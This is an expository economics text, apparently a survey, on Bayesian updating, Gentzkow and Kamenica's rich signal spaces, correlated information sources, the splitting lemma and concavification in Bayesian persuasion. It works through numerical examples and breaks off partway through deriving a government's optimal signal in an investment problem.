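# Rich signal spaces and information design: modelling agents who learn from signals and act on posterior beliefs

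## States, priors and Bayesian updating

Information design is a branch of economics and game theory that studies how the information people receive changes what they do. A school that issues only coarse grades can improve its students' job prospects. A navigation service can reduce congestion by giving drivers noisy traffic reports, and a regulator might do some good by publishing only part of what it knows about the solvency of banks. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) opens with these cases and contrasts the field with the older theory of mechanism design. A mechanism designer takes what each person knows as fixed and chooses the rules of the game, while an information designer does the reverse.

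In these models, an agent does not know some fact that matters to her, and she holds a probability for each way the fact could turn out. She then observes something related to it, revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff under the revised probabilities. A rich signal space places every source of information that any agent could observe in a single probability space, so the description of one source also specifies how its errors are statistically related to those of all the others.

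### The state and the prior

The state is the unknown fact. A judge faces two states, guilty and innocent. An employer reading a transcript faces one state for each level of ability worth distinguishing. A typical state is denoted ω, and the set of all states, which is finite throughout, is denoted Ω. The state need not be the full truth. Kamenica points out that no prosecutor can be sure of uncovering everything, but that a theorist can redefine the state as whatever the most thorough feasible investigation would find, without changing the analysis.

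The prior, μ0, is the probability distribution over states that the agent holds before she observes anything. In some applications it is a frequency, such as the distribution of ability among a school's students or the share of road miles that the police patrol. In others it is a personal judgment. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, defined a person's subjective probabilities by her own choices and objective probabilities by long-run frequencies, and found it convenient to treat her subjective probabilities as estimates of the objective ones. Most of the models below give all agents the same prior, which is a strong and disputed assumption.

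### Bayes' rule

Evidence bears on the state through likelihoods. What the agent observes is a signal realization, s, and the likelihood p(s | ω) is the probability that she observes s when the state is ω. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, use a small example that will serve here too. There are two states, L and R, and a source that yields either l or r. In state L it yields l with probability 0.7 and r with probability 0.3. In state R the numbers switch: l with probability 0.3 and r with probability 0.7. Suppose also that the two states are equally likely. Multiplying each likelihood by the prior probability of its state gives the probability of every combination:

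| | State L | State R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realization l | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Realization r | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

An agent who observes l knows that she is in the top row. Within that row L has 0.35 out of 0.50, so her new probability for L is 0.7. If she observes r, it is 0.15 out of 0.50, or 0.3. These new probabilities are her posterior, and the general formula, Bayes' rule, does the same division for any number of states:

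μs(ω) = p(s | ω) μ0(ω) / p(s), where p(s) = Σω p(s | ω) μ0(ω).

The posterior can be read as a frequency. Over 1,000 repetitions, the agent should expect about 500 realizations of l, of which about 350 come from state L. If her prior and likelihoods are right, her beliefs are well calibrated, so when she believes L with probability 0.7, L is the true state about 70 percent of the time.

In this example the likelihood of l in state L and the posterior on L after l are both 0.7 because the numbers are symmetric. If the prior on L were 0.2, the same source would yield l with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, and the posterior on L after l would be 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37. With two states, the prior and the evidence are easiest to separate in odds form, where the posterior odds of L against R equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio p(s | L)/p(s | R). For l that ratio is 7/3 whatever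 the prior, so the evidence is equally strong in both cases.

The formula itself is arithmetic. Conditionalization is the further claim that a rational person ought to adopt the result as her new belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the principle applies to evidence that the person becomes certain of, that had a prior probability above zero, and that makes up everything she has newly learned. The last condition matters because updating on only part of what she has learned can give the wrong posterior. Suppose the agent sees l and then finds out that a colleague ran the same source two more times, independently, and threw away two readings of r. The posterior of 0.7 is no longer right. All three readings together have probability 0.063 in state L and 0.147 in state R, which puts her posterior on L at 0.3.

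### Why beliefs average to the prior

Before the agent looks at the source, she knows that her posterior will be 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability. The average is 0.5, which is her prior. With a prior of 0.2, the posteriors are 0.14/0.38 and 0.06/0.62, which occur with probabilities 0.38 and 0.62. Their weighted average is 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.2, which is again the prior.

This holds for every source and every prior. Multiply Bayes' rule through by p(s) and add up over all realizations:

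Σs p(s) μs(ω) = Σs p(s | ω) μ0(ω) = μ0(ω).

The last step uses only the fact that the likelihoods for each state sum to one, since the source must yield some signal. The result is an instance of the law of total expectation, also called the law of iterated expectations, by which the average of a conditional average is the overall average. The law applies because the posterior probability of ω is the conditional average of a variable that equals one when the state is ω and zero otherwise. The posteriors a source can lead to, each with its probability, form a distribution of posteriors. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calls such a distribution Bayes-plausible when its average equals the prior.

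The property implies that an agent cannot expect evidence to raise her probability for L, because if she did, she should have raised it already. If one realization would raise her probability, another must lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. For example, if her prior is 0.5 and a source gives her a posterior of 0.9 one time in ten, her posterior must average about 0.456 the other nine times.

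The agent's expected posterior equals her prior when the average is taken over both states, weighted by that prior. Within a single state, her beliefs drift toward the truth on average. When the state is L, the source above moves her belief in L to 0.7 with probability 0.7 and to 0.3 with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.58. In state R the average is 0.42. An onlooker with a different prior will also expect drift. Someone who gives L a probability of 0.8 expects the source to yield l with probability 0.62, and so expects the agent's belief to move from 0.5 to about 0.55. Two people with different priors can therefore disagree about which way the same evidence is likely to move a third person's belief.

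### Choosing an action at the posterior

Beliefs matter in these models because agents act on them. Let u(a, ω) be the agent's utility from action a in state ω. Her expected utility from a, when she holds belief μ, is the average of that utility over the states, with her probabilities as weights:

Σω μ(ω) u(a, ω).

The agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under her posterior. Harsanyi's Bayesian hypothesis is the assumption that each player assigns probabilities to everything she does not know and then maximizes her expected payoff. Kamenica describes such an agent's behavior as mechanical, since she has nothing left to deliberate about once she knows the source and sees the realization.

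Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, work through an investment problem that shows the rule at its simplest. A firm can invest or not. There is a bad state and a good state, equally likely, with these payoffs:

| | Bad state | Good state |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | −1 | 0.55 |
| Do not invest | 0 | 0 |

Bergemann and Morris write x for the gain in the good state, allow it to be any number between 0 and 1, and use 0.55 when they draw their graphs. Let μ be the firm's probability for the good state. Investing has expected utility 0.55μ − (1 − μ), and not investing has expected utility 0. The firm therefore invests when

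0.55μ − (1 − μ) ≥ 0, which means μ ≥ 1/1.55 ≈ 0.645.

For a general x the threshold is 1/(1 + x). Since x is below 1, the threshold is above one half, and at the prior the firm does not invest because its expected payoff from investing would be −0.225. Bergemann and Morris also include a government that wants the firm to invest in either state and can influence it only through information. The theory of persuasion covers the government's problem.

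The firm is indifferent at exactly 0.645, so the theorist has to specify what it does. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent agent does what the person supplying the information prefers. This assumption matters because the best way to persuade someone often leaves her exactly indifferent.

If the firm has access to the 0.7 source from the earlier example, with L as the good state, its posterior after l is 0.7. This is above the threshold, so the firm invests, for an expected gain of 0.7 × 0.55 − 0.3 = 0.085. After r its posterior is 0.3 and it does not invest. Since l occurs half the time, access to the source is worth 0.0425 to the firm on average. A source that always revealed the state would be worth 0.275, because the firm would invest only in the good state, which occurs half the time.

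A source with accuracy 0.6 instead of 0.7 would be worth nothing to the firm. It would move the firm's belief to 0.6 or 0.4, both below 0.645, so the firm would stay out either way. Bergemann and Morris make the same point about a firm whose own information has accuracy 0.6, which takes the same action whatever that information is. The value of a source therefore depends on the decision as well as on the source, and a firm with a threshold of 0.55 would pay for the source with accuracy 0.6.

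The calculation depends only on which posteriors the source produces and how often. A laboratory test and a rumor that both give the firm a posterior of 0.7 lead it to the same action. For a single agent with a single source, a theorist can therefore ignore the physical details and work with the distribution of posteriors. With several agents, that distribution is not enough, because each agent also cares about what the others have seen.

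### Where the framework came from

Statisticians came to the subject by asking which of two experiments to run. H. F. Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and Seymour Sherman had proposed ranking one experiment above another if, in every decision problem, it let a statistician achieve any level of risk achievable with the other. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) considered a second criterion, which ranks one experiment above another if someone who sees its result can simulate the other experiment by adding random noise, without knowing the state. He asked whether the two criteria always agree, and returned to the question in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

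Game theorists had a different difficulty, which was how to model players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. Harsanyi considered two firms that compete on price, neither sure of the other's costs. Each needs a belief about the other's costs, a belief about the other's belief about its own costs, and so on without end. He asked whether a theorist could replace this regress with one lottery, whose odds everyone knows, that gives each player a "type", a bundle of payoffs, resources and information that only that player sees. At about the same time, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns were advising the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where, as Kamenica recounts, people worried that American negotiating tactics might reveal the nature of the American arsenal. The three studied how far a player should exploit what she knows when an opponent is watching her moves. In 1976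 Aumann represented each person's information as a partition, which divides all the possible situations into cells. The person learns only which cell contains the actual situation. He asked whether two people with the same prior could hold different posteriors if each knew the other's posterior, knew that the other knew hers, and so on.

Statisticians described information sources with likelihoods, and game theorists used partitions. Green and Stokey (1978), in *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons*, observed that either method can describe any single source. They asked whether, when one source is more informative than another, both can always be written as partitions of the same space, with the more informative source having the finer partition. Kamenica and Gentzkow asked whether a sender can gain by choosing what evidence a rational receiver will see, even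 when the receiver knows exactly why the sender chose it. Gentzkow and Kamenica extended this to several senders and asked whether competition between them reveals more information. The answer depends on what a receiver learns from two senders' evidence together, which the likelihoods of each source alone don't determine. They therefore defined a signal as a partition of the set of pairs of a state and a random number between 0 and 1. *Privacy-Constrained Signals* (2025) builds its signals from the same two components.

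## A signal as a partition of states and noise

After one reading from the 0.7 source, an agent can work out her posterior from the likelihoods. With readings from two such sources, she also needs to know how their errors are related. Two readings of l are much stronger evidence if they come from two laboratories that work separately than if they come from two newspapers that print the same agency report. A model of several sources therefore has to describe how their errors are related as well as the likelihoods for each source.

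### Two descriptions of a source

Green and Stokey compared two ways to describe a source. One, the likelihood description, consists of a set Y of possible observations and, for each state, a probability distribution over Y. For the 0.7 source, Y contains l and r. Economists often call a source in this form an experiment.

The partition description consists of a set X, a partition of X into cells, and a joint probability distribution over states and elements of X that gives each state its prior probability. The agent learns which cell contains the actual element of X. Her posterior on a state is the joint probability of that state and that cell, divided by the cell's probability.

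Either description can be converted into the other in one step. To turn likelihoods into a partition, let X be the set of observations, make each observation its own cell, and give each pair of a state and an observation a probability equal to the prior times the likelihood. For the 0.7 source with equally likely states, this reproduces the table of joint probabilities from the discussion of Bayes' rule. To turn a partition into likelihoods, compute the conditional probability of each cell in each state.

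Green and Stokey granted that the likelihood description is simpler for a single source, where the set X seems unnecessary. They wanted partitions for comparing sources. If two sources are partitions of the same X under the same joint distribution, and one partition is finer, its observer is clearly at least as well informed. They also proved that whenever one source is more informative than another, the two can be represented in this way. Their paper did not appear in a journal until 2022, after others had built on it.

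### The definition

Green and Stokey built a new X for each pair of sources they compared, whereas Gentzkow and Kamenica use one space for every source that anyone might observe. They pair the state ω with a random number x, which is uniformly distributed on [0,1] and independent of ω. This number represents everything other than the state that affects what any source yields, such as measurement error, chance in sampling or a coin that someone tosses before writing a report.

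A signal, π, is a finite partition of Ω × [0,1], the set of all pairs (ω, x). Its cells must be non-empty and measurable, which means that the part of a cell belonging to each state has a well-defined length. A signal realization s is one of the cells. The agent observes which cell contains the actual pair (ω, x), but she sees neither ω nor x directly. Since x is uniform, the probability that it falls in a given part of the interval is the length of that part. The likelihood of s in state ω is therefore the length of the slice of s at ω:

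p(s | ω) = λ({x : (ω, x) ∈ s}),

where λ denotes length. With these likelihoods, Bayes' rule gives the posterior after s as before. If a cell has probability zero, the rule gives no answer, and Gentzkow and Kamenica allow any belief there. The posterior depends only on the cell. Two signals that share a cell lead to the same belief when that cell occurs, however they divide up the rest of the space.

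Green and Stokey relate the elements of X to the state through the joint distribution and partition X alone. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's version, x is independent of the state, and a signal conveys information about the state by cutting the interval at different places in different states.

The 0.7 source becomes a signal with two cells:

l = L × [0, 0.7] ∪ R × [0, 0.3]

r = L × [0.7, 1] ∪ R × [0.3, 1]

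The slice of l has length 0.7 at L and 0.3 at R, as it should. (The boundary points appear in both cells as written. A careful version would assign each to one cell, but single points have no length, so the choice has no effect on any probability.)

In *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability*, Cheng, Kim and Tam (2026) represent a signal by drawing one copy of the unit interval for each state and painting it, with one color for each realization. The likelihoods fix how much of each color an interval contains but not where the colors go, so one can cut up and rearrange the segments within an interval without changing any likelihood.

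With the arrangement above, the source yields l in both states when x is below 0.3, and r in both states when x is above 0.7. The reading depends on the state only when x is between 0.3 and 0.7, and there it is always correct. A different arrangement assigns l to [0, 0.7] in state L and to [0.7, 1] in state R, so the source is correct when x is below 0.7 and wrong otherwise. An agent with access to only one of these sources has no reason to care which one it is.

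The noise variable also lets a partition represent an imperfect source. Without it, the two states L and R have only two partitions, one that separates them and one that doesn't, so a source is either perfect or useless. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) begins with partitions of a finite set of outcomes, where a signal can only merge outcomes, and then attaches uniform random numbers to the outcomes so that partitions can also represent noisy versions of a signal.

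### Three second sources with the same accuracy

Das and Kamenica point out in *Representations of Information Structures* that even if two agents' sources have identical likelihoods, an outsider cannot tell whether the second is redundant. To see how much this can matter, suppose the agent has the signal of accuracy 0.7 with cells l and r, and a second signal, also of accuracy 0.7, with cells l′ and r′. Here are three candidates for the second signal.

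- The copy has exactly the same cells, so l′ = l and r′ = r.
- The independent signal has l′ = L × ([0, 0.49] ∪ [0.7, 0.91]) ∪ R × ([0, 0.09] ∪ [0.3, 0.51]). In state L it takes up 70 percent of l and 70 percent of r, and in state R it takes up 30 percent of each. Within each state, the first reading is therefore no guide to the second.
- The reversed signal has l′ = L × [0.3, 1] ∪ R × [0.7, 1]. It is the first signal with the interval read from right to left.

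An agent who sees both signals learns which cell of each contains (ω, x), so she knows that it lies in the overlap of the two cells. The table gives the length of each overlap, first in state L and then in state R.

| Readings | Copy | Independent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| l and l′ | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.49, 0.09 | 0.40, 0 |
| l and r′ | 0, 0 | 0.21, 0.21 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| r and l′ | 0, 0 | 0.21, 0.21 | 0.30, 0.30 |
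| r and r′ | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.09, 0.49 | 0, 0.40 |

In every column the first two rows add up to 0.70 and 0.30, because the first signal is the same throughout. The rows with l′ also add up to 0.70 and 0.30, because all three candidates have the same likelihoods.

With equally likely states, the posterior on L is the first number in a cell of the table divided by the sum of the cell's two numbers. The copy gives a posterior of 0.7 or 0.3, the same as the first signal alone. With the independent signal, the posterior is 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84, after two readings of l, 0.5 after conflicting readings, and about 0.16 after two readings of r. With the reversed signal, two matching readings reveal the state for certain, which happens with probability 0.4. Otherwise the posterior is 0.5.

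When x is below 0.3, the first signal yields l and the reversed signal yields r′, whatever the state. When x is above 0.7, they yield r and l′, whatever the state. The two readings therefore match only when x is in the middle range, where both are correct, so matching readings are conclusive.

An experiment omits every difference between the three columns. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, therefore describe a signal as specifying a source's correlation with the state and with other signals. The overlaps also determine what an agent who has seen only one reading should believe about the other agent's belief.

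### How much a second source can add

Cheng and Börgers (2024), in *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation*, consider a decision maker who hears two honest experts. There are two equally likely states, each expert has two possible readings, and each expert's accuracy is fixed. They show that two numbers, one for each state, then describe every possible pairing of the experts' signals. Each number is the probability in that state that the first expert is right and the second is wrong. When both experts have accuracy 0.7, each number can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.3. Of the three pairings above, the copy has 0 in both states, the independent signal has 0.21 in both, and the reversed signal has 0.3 in both.

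Cheng and Börgers proved that when both numbers lie strictly inside their ranges, some other pairing of the same experts is at least as valuable in every decision problem and more valuable in some. Independence always falls inside the ranges, so a conditionally independent second opinion is never the best one with a given accuracy. They acknowledge that a committee may be unable to recruit the better combination. Economists often assume independence for convenience, but in a model where someone chooses the sources, this would rule out the most useful ones.

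More frequent disagreement can make agreement more informative, as it did when the posterior after two readings of l rose from 0.7 to 0.84 and then to 1. It can also make disagreement informative. For example, a second signal could match the reversed signal in state L and the copy in state R, so that l′ = L × [0.3, 1] ∪ R × [0, 0.3]. Its accuracy is again 0.7. The two signals never disagree in state R, so disagreement reveals L. Two readings of r reveal R, and two readings of l give L a posterior of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. This pair reveals the state with probability 0.65.

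Accuracy can even be a poor guide to whether a second source is worth anything. Consider a signal with the cells

m = L × [0, 0.7] ∪ R × [0.3, 1] and n = L × [0.7, 1] ∪ R × [0, 0.3].

The slice of m has length 0.7 in both states, so an agent who sees only this signal learns nothing about the state. But m is the set of pairs (ω, x) at which the 0.7 source is correct. An agent who sees both signals knows the source's reading and whether it is correct, so she knows the state.

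Cheng and colleagues study messages of this sort. In their model, a sender wants to inform a receiver, while an outside observer who sees the message must learn nothing about the state from it. The message can then inform the receiver only through its correlation with what she already observes. They cite a general condition, due to Cavounidis and coauthors, for when such a message can fully reveal the state in combination with a source. The likelihoods of each source realization must add up to at most one across the states. In the painted picture, the message gives the receiver the location and the source gives her the color. Together they identify the state if no location has the same color in two states, which is impossible when a color's segments have a total length above one. For the 0.7 source, both totals are exactly one, so the condition just holds. It fails for a source that yields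 l with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.5 in the other, because the total for l is 1.4.

The table shows what these differences are worth to the investing firm from the earlier example, with L again as the good state. It gives the value to the firm of seeing the 0.7 source together with each second signal.

| Second signal | Probability that the pair reveals the state | Value of the pair to the firm |
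|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 0.0425 |
| Independent | 0 | 0.090 |
| Reversed | 0.40 | 0.110 |
| Reversed in L, copy in R | 0.65 | 0.165 |
| Report on whether the 0.7 source is correct | 1 | 0.275 |

The last signal would be worthless to the firm without the 0.7 source, and it is the most valuable of the five with it.

### Refinement, join and meet

Because signals are partitions of the same space, simple set operations are enough to combine and order them. Signal π1 refines signal π2 if every cell of π1 lies inside a cell of π2, so anyone who observes π1 also knows what an observer of π2 sees. Refinement is an order because every signal refines itself, refinement is transitive, and two signals that refine each other are identical. The order is only partial because in many pairs, such as the 0.7 source and the reversed signal, neither signal refines the other.

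The join of two signals, written π1 ∨ π2, is their coarsest common refinement. Its cells are the non-empty overlaps between a cell of π1 and a cell of π2. There are finitely many overlaps, they cover the whole space and no two of them intersect, so they form a signal, and it refines both π1 and π2. Any other signal that refines both also refines the join, because each of its cells lies inside one cell of π1 and one cell of π2, and so inside their overlap. The overlaps in the first table are the cells of the three joins. Observing a join is equivalent to observing both signals.

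The meet, π1 ∧ π2, is the finest signal that both π1 and π2 refine. Two points of Ω × [0,1] are linked if they share a cell of π1 or a cell of π2, and each cell of the meet consists of all the points connected by chains of links. Each of these cells is a union of cells of π1 and also a union of cells of π2. Any signal that both π1 and π2 refine must keep linked points together, so it cannot be finer than this one. Someone who observes either signal knows which cell of the meet has occurred. When the second signal is a copy of the 0.7 source, the meet is the 0.7 source itself. When the second signal is the reversed one, l and r each overlap both l′ and r′, so chains of links connect the whole space and the meet has a single cell, which carries no information.

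Every pair of signals has a join and a meet, so the signals form a lattice under refinement. The single-cell signal is at the bottom, and there is no signal at the top because every signal has a cell that can be split further. Even the signal that reveals the state, with one cell {ω} × [0,1] for each ω, has refinements, although these add information only about x.

The join lets economists add sources of information together. *Selling supplemental information* (2025) uses Gentzkow and Kamenica's definition for this reason, in a model of a decision maker who already has private information and may acquire more. Distributions of posteriors cannot be combined this way. The copy, the independent signal and the reversed signal all induce the same distribution, with posteriors of 0.7 and 0.3 equally likely, yet each has a different join with the 0.7 source.

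Refining a signal does not always make it more informative about the state. Splitting l into L × [0, 0.35] ∪ R × [0, 0.15] and the remainder of l, for example, gives two pieces that both still lead to a posterior of 0.7. Green and Stokey treat the original partition and the split one as representing the same source. A more informative signal also need not be finer. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of a two-cell signal that reveals the state and a useless ten-cell signal whose cells each have the same probability in both states. The revealing signal cannot refine the useless one, since it has fewer cells. Someone who observes the revealing signal knows the state but not which of the ten realizations an observer of the useless signal saw.

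The join also makes redundancy precise. In *Information Hierarchies*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2021) call one signal statistically redundant given another if observing both leads to the same distribution of posteriors as observing the other alone. The copy is redundant in this sense, but the signal with cells m and n is not, even though observing it alone leaves beliefs at the prior.

### What makes the space rich

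The rich signal space is the set of all signals. It contains every finite experiment, because a theorist can lay segments of the required lengths end to end in each state and collect the segments that belong to the same realization. It also contains signals correlated with any given signal in every possible way. Given a signal π, suppose the theorist wants a new signal that yields realization t with some chosen probability for each state and each cell of π. She cuts each cell's slice at each state in the chosen proportions and collects all the pieces labeled t into one cell. This always works because any slice with positive length can be cut in any proportions. The independent signal above was built this way, with proportions of 0.7 and 0.3. For a third signal, she applies the procedure to the join of the first two, and so on.

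*Not Strassen's theorem* (Sinander, 2026) uses a general definition of richness from probability theory. A probability space is rich relative to a random variable, such as the state, if it also contains a uniformly distributed variable independent of that random variable. Any space can be enlarged to meet this condition by pairing each of its points with every number in [0,1], as Gentzkow and Kamenica do with Ω. If a space is rich relative to the state, then for any distribution of observations conditional on the state, the space has a random variable with that distribution. Sinander remarks that economists rely on such conditions everywhere, usually without stating them.

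One noise variable is enough even for several independent sources, because a single uniform number contains many independent ones. If x is written in binary, its odd-numbered digits form one new number and its even-numbered digits form another. Both new numbers are uniform, and they are independent of each other. Using the interval [0,1] also loses no generality. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026), a paper on statistical models that generate outcomes from inputs and random noise, starts from a known lemma that any random outcome can be written as a function of the input and one independent noise variable. The noise can have any distribution on the real line that gives no single value positive probability, since its distribution function converts it into a uniform variable. One dimension of noise is enough even for an outcome with many dimensions, although the function may be highly discontinuous.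 This is a problem when estimating the function from data, but not in theoretical work that only needs the function to exist.

### Finite cells and noise out of reach

The definition allows only finitely many cells. A thermometer with normally distributed error has a continuum of possible readings, so it is not a signal in this sense, but one that rounds to the nearest tenth of a degree over a limited range is. Gentzkow and Kamenica argue that the restriction loses no generality when the state space is finite. It also prevents any signal from fully revealing x. If one agent could observe x, every other source would be a function of the state and her observation, so no other source could have errors independent of hers. For the same reason, the join of infinitely many signals may not be a signal. A signal that reports one binary digit of x has two cells, but all such signals together would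 reveal x.

A more serious limit is Gentzkow and Kamenica's assumption that each designer can choose any signal in the space, including one whose errors depend on another designer's errors in whatever way she likes. Two instruments with unrelated errors fit easily into the framework, as the independent signal shows. Gentzkow and Kamenica suggest that the assumption is reasonable when all the designers can see the results of a fixed set of experiments and each chooses a rule that turns those results into a report. For example, two companies that report on the same clinical trials could make their reports agree or conflict as they wished.

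If each company ran its own trial on its own patients, neither could coordinate its report with the other's sampling error, so neither could choose the reversed signal. Gentzkow and Kamenica list other cases that break the assumption. One designer may have better access to certain kinds of information, a designer may be unable to avoid learning some information, or the technology may be too coarse to produce every likelihood. In such cases each designer can choose only from a subset of the signals, and they note that their main results require the full set.

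## Which posterior beliefs a signal can produce, and how a designer chooses among them

A firm with one source of information acts on its posterior, so anyone who wants to influence the firm through that source needs to know which posteriors a signal can produce, and how often. Bayes' rule requires the posteriors to average to the prior, and this is the only restriction when every signal is available.

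### The splitting lemma

Each signal π produces a distribution of posteriors τ, in which the probability of a belief μ is the total probability of the cells that lead to μ. Every such τ is Bayes-plausible, by the averaging argument above. The converse is the splitting lemma, named for the way a signal splits the prior into posteriors. For any Bayes-plausible distribution over finitely many beliefs, there is a signal that produces it. Aumann and Maschler used the lemma in their work on repeated games, and Kamenica and Gentzkow built their theory of persuasion on it. Summarizing information by its distribution of posteriors is an older practice, which Gentzkow and Kamenica trace to Blackwell's 1953 paper.

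Their proof consists of cutting intervals. Take a Bayes-plausible τ and a state ω with positive prior probability. Cut that state's copy of [0,1] into one segment for each posterior μ that τ allows, and give the segment the length

μ(ω) τ(μ) / μ0(ω).

These segments fill the interval exactly, because Bayes-plausibility makes the numerators add up to μ0(ω). Do the same in every state, and collect all the segments that belong to μ into one cell, sμ. The probability of the cell is

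p(sμ) = Σω μ0(ω) × μ(ω) τ(μ) / μ0(ω) = τ(μ) Σω μ(ω) = τ(μ),

as it should be. Within the cell, state ω accounts for a probability of μ(ω) τ(μ), so its share of the cell is μ(ω), which is the posterior that the cell was meant to produce.

Suppose, for example, that L and R are equally likely and that someone wants an agent to end up with a belief in L of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.2. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 make these average to 0.5, and the formula gives the lengths:

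| Posterior on L | Probability | Length in state L | Length in state R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The lemma also limits how often a signal can produce a strong belief. If the agent's posterior on L is at least q with probability m, then her average posterior is at least mq, since no belief is below zero. That average must equal the prior μ0, so m can be at most μ0/q. A signal that splits the prior into the beliefs 0 and q reaches this limit. With a prior of 0.5, no signal can raise her belief to 0.9 or higher more than 56 percent of the time.

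The same cutting works inside a single cell. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that if the agent has already seen a realization s, a further signal can produce any distribution of beliefs that averages to her current belief μs. For example, after an r from the 0.7 source, her belief in L is 0.3. A further signal can split this evenly into 0.6 and 0 by putting all of r's slice in state L, which has length 0.3, into one new cell with a piece of length 0.2 from r's slice in state R. Gentzkow and Kamenica need this result for their model of several senders, in which each can add to what the others reveal.

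### What a distribution of posteriors leaves out

Replacing a signal with its τ discards the correlations that distinguish the copy, the independent signal and the reversed signal, and merges any cells that lead to the same belief.

Apart from that merging, the likelihoods can be recovered from τ and the prior, because the formula for the segments gives the probability of each posterior in each state. But τ depends on the prior as well as on the source, so a designer who chooses a distribution of posteriors must know the receiver's prior and what else the receiver can observe.

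If the receiver has no other source of information, the designer needs at most one cell for each action. Suppose two cells both lead the firm to invest, and the designer merges them. The firm's belief in the merged cell is a weighted average of its beliefs in the two original cells. Expected payoffs are linear in beliefs, so if investing was best at both old beliefs, it is also best at the new one. With one cell for each action, the receiver can read each cell as a recommendation. Kamenica and Gentzkow call such a signal straightforward, and a version of the same argument covers games with several players.

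### One sender and one receiver

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a sender (he) wants to influence the action of a receiver (she) who has the same prior. The sender chooses a signal before learning anything about the state, and the receiver sees which one he chose. Chance then determines the state and the noise, and the receiver sees which cell has occurred, updates her beliefs, and acts. Once the sender has chosen a signal, he can neither switch to another nor misreport the realization. This is the commitment assumption, and most of the criticism of the model concerns it.

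The sender has his own utility function, v(a, ω), over the receiver's action and the state. When the receiver holds the belief μ, she takes her best action, a\*(μ), and the sender's expected utility is

v̂(μ) = Σω μ(ω) v(a\*(μ), ω).

The receiver's posterior belief determines what they do, and it also gives the probabilities the sender uses to average over states. As Kamenica explains, the second role depends on the receiver's beliefs being well calibrated.

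The value of a signal to the sender is the average of v̂ over the posteriors it produces. Because of the splitting lemma, he can ignore partitions and choose the distribution directly. He picks τ to maximize

Σμ τ(μ) v̂(μ), subject to Σμ τ(μ) μ = μ0.

### Concavification

With two states, a belief is a single number and v̂ is a curve. A signal that produces two posteriors corresponds to a straight line joining two points on the curve, and the signal's value is the height of that line at the prior, μ0. The sender wants the line that is highest there. The concavification of v̂, written V, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v̂. It looks like a string stretched tight over the top of the curve. The value of the best signal is V(μ0).

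No signal can give the sender more than V(μ0), because v̂ is never above V, so the average of v̂ over the posteriors is at most the average of V. Since V is concave, its average is at most its value at the average belief, which is the prior μ0. Some signal achieves V(μ0), because V(μ0) is itself an average of values of v̂ at beliefs that average to μ0. The weights in that average form a Bayes-plausible distribution, and the splitting lemma turns it into a signal. The argument needs v̂ to take the higher value wherever it jumps, which the convention that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers ensures. Kamenica adds that the sender never needs more cells than there are states, or than there are actions if those are fewer.

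The sender does best by revealing nothing if v̂ is concave, because V then equals v̂, and by revealing everything if v̂ is convex. A sender with the same utility function as the receiver has a convex v̂, because it is the highest of several straight lines, one for each action.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains from some signal if there is a belief he would rather share with the receiver than have her act on the prior, and if she strictly prefers one action to the others at the prior. With finitely many actions, the second condition holds at almost every prior. When both conditions hold, the sender can split the prior into the belief he would like to share, which arises with small probability, and a belief very close to the prior, at which the receiver does what she would have done anyway. He gains when the first belief arises and otherwise loses nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow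 warn that the gain may become arbitrarily small as the number of actions grows.

Aumann and Maschler developed concavification in 1966 to study two players who repeat one of two zero-sum games forever, when only one of them knows which game it is. The other sees the informed player's moves but not the payoffs. The informed player must decide how much to reveal through those moves, which is mathematically the same problem as the sender's. Kamenica observes that for decades researchers used the method for little besides repeated games, and suggests that later work needed a model in which someone explicitly chooses the information.

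Concavification gives a complete picture only when there are two or three states. With many states, concavifying the sender's payoff as a function of the receiver's average estimate of the state can overstate what he can achieve, even if her action depends only on that estimate. Suppose the state is uniform between 0 and 1, and the receiver acts as the sender wishes if her estimate is at least 0.7. Concavifying over estimates gives a success probability of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. That would require her to estimate the state at exactly 0 with probability 0.29, which is impossible when low states are spread over a range. The sender's best signal reports whether the state is above 0.4. The average state above 0.4 is 0.7, so he succeeds with probability 0.6.

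Signal costs are easier to accommodate. If a signal's cost is the expected fall in some measure of the receiver's uncertainty, the sender adds that measure to v̂ and concavifies the sum. Kamenica reports a result by Dughmi and Xu that computing the sender's best payoff is intractable in general, although an algorithm can quickly find nearly optimal signals if the receiver tolerates small losses.

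### The government's best signal

In the investment problem from Bergemann and Morris, the firm invests once its belief μ in the good state reaches 1/1.55 ≈ 0.645. Whatever the state, the government gets 1 if the firm invests and 0 otherwise, so v̂ is 0 below that threshold and 1 from there on. The concavification rises in a straight line from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 0.645, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.5, its height is 0.5 × 1.55 = 0.775.

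The line that passes above the prior joins the beliefs 0 and 0.645, so these are the two posteriors, with probabilities 0.225 and 0.775. Applying the formula for the segments gives the signal

invest = good × [0, 1] ∪ bad × [0, 0.55]

do not invest = bad × (0.55, 1].

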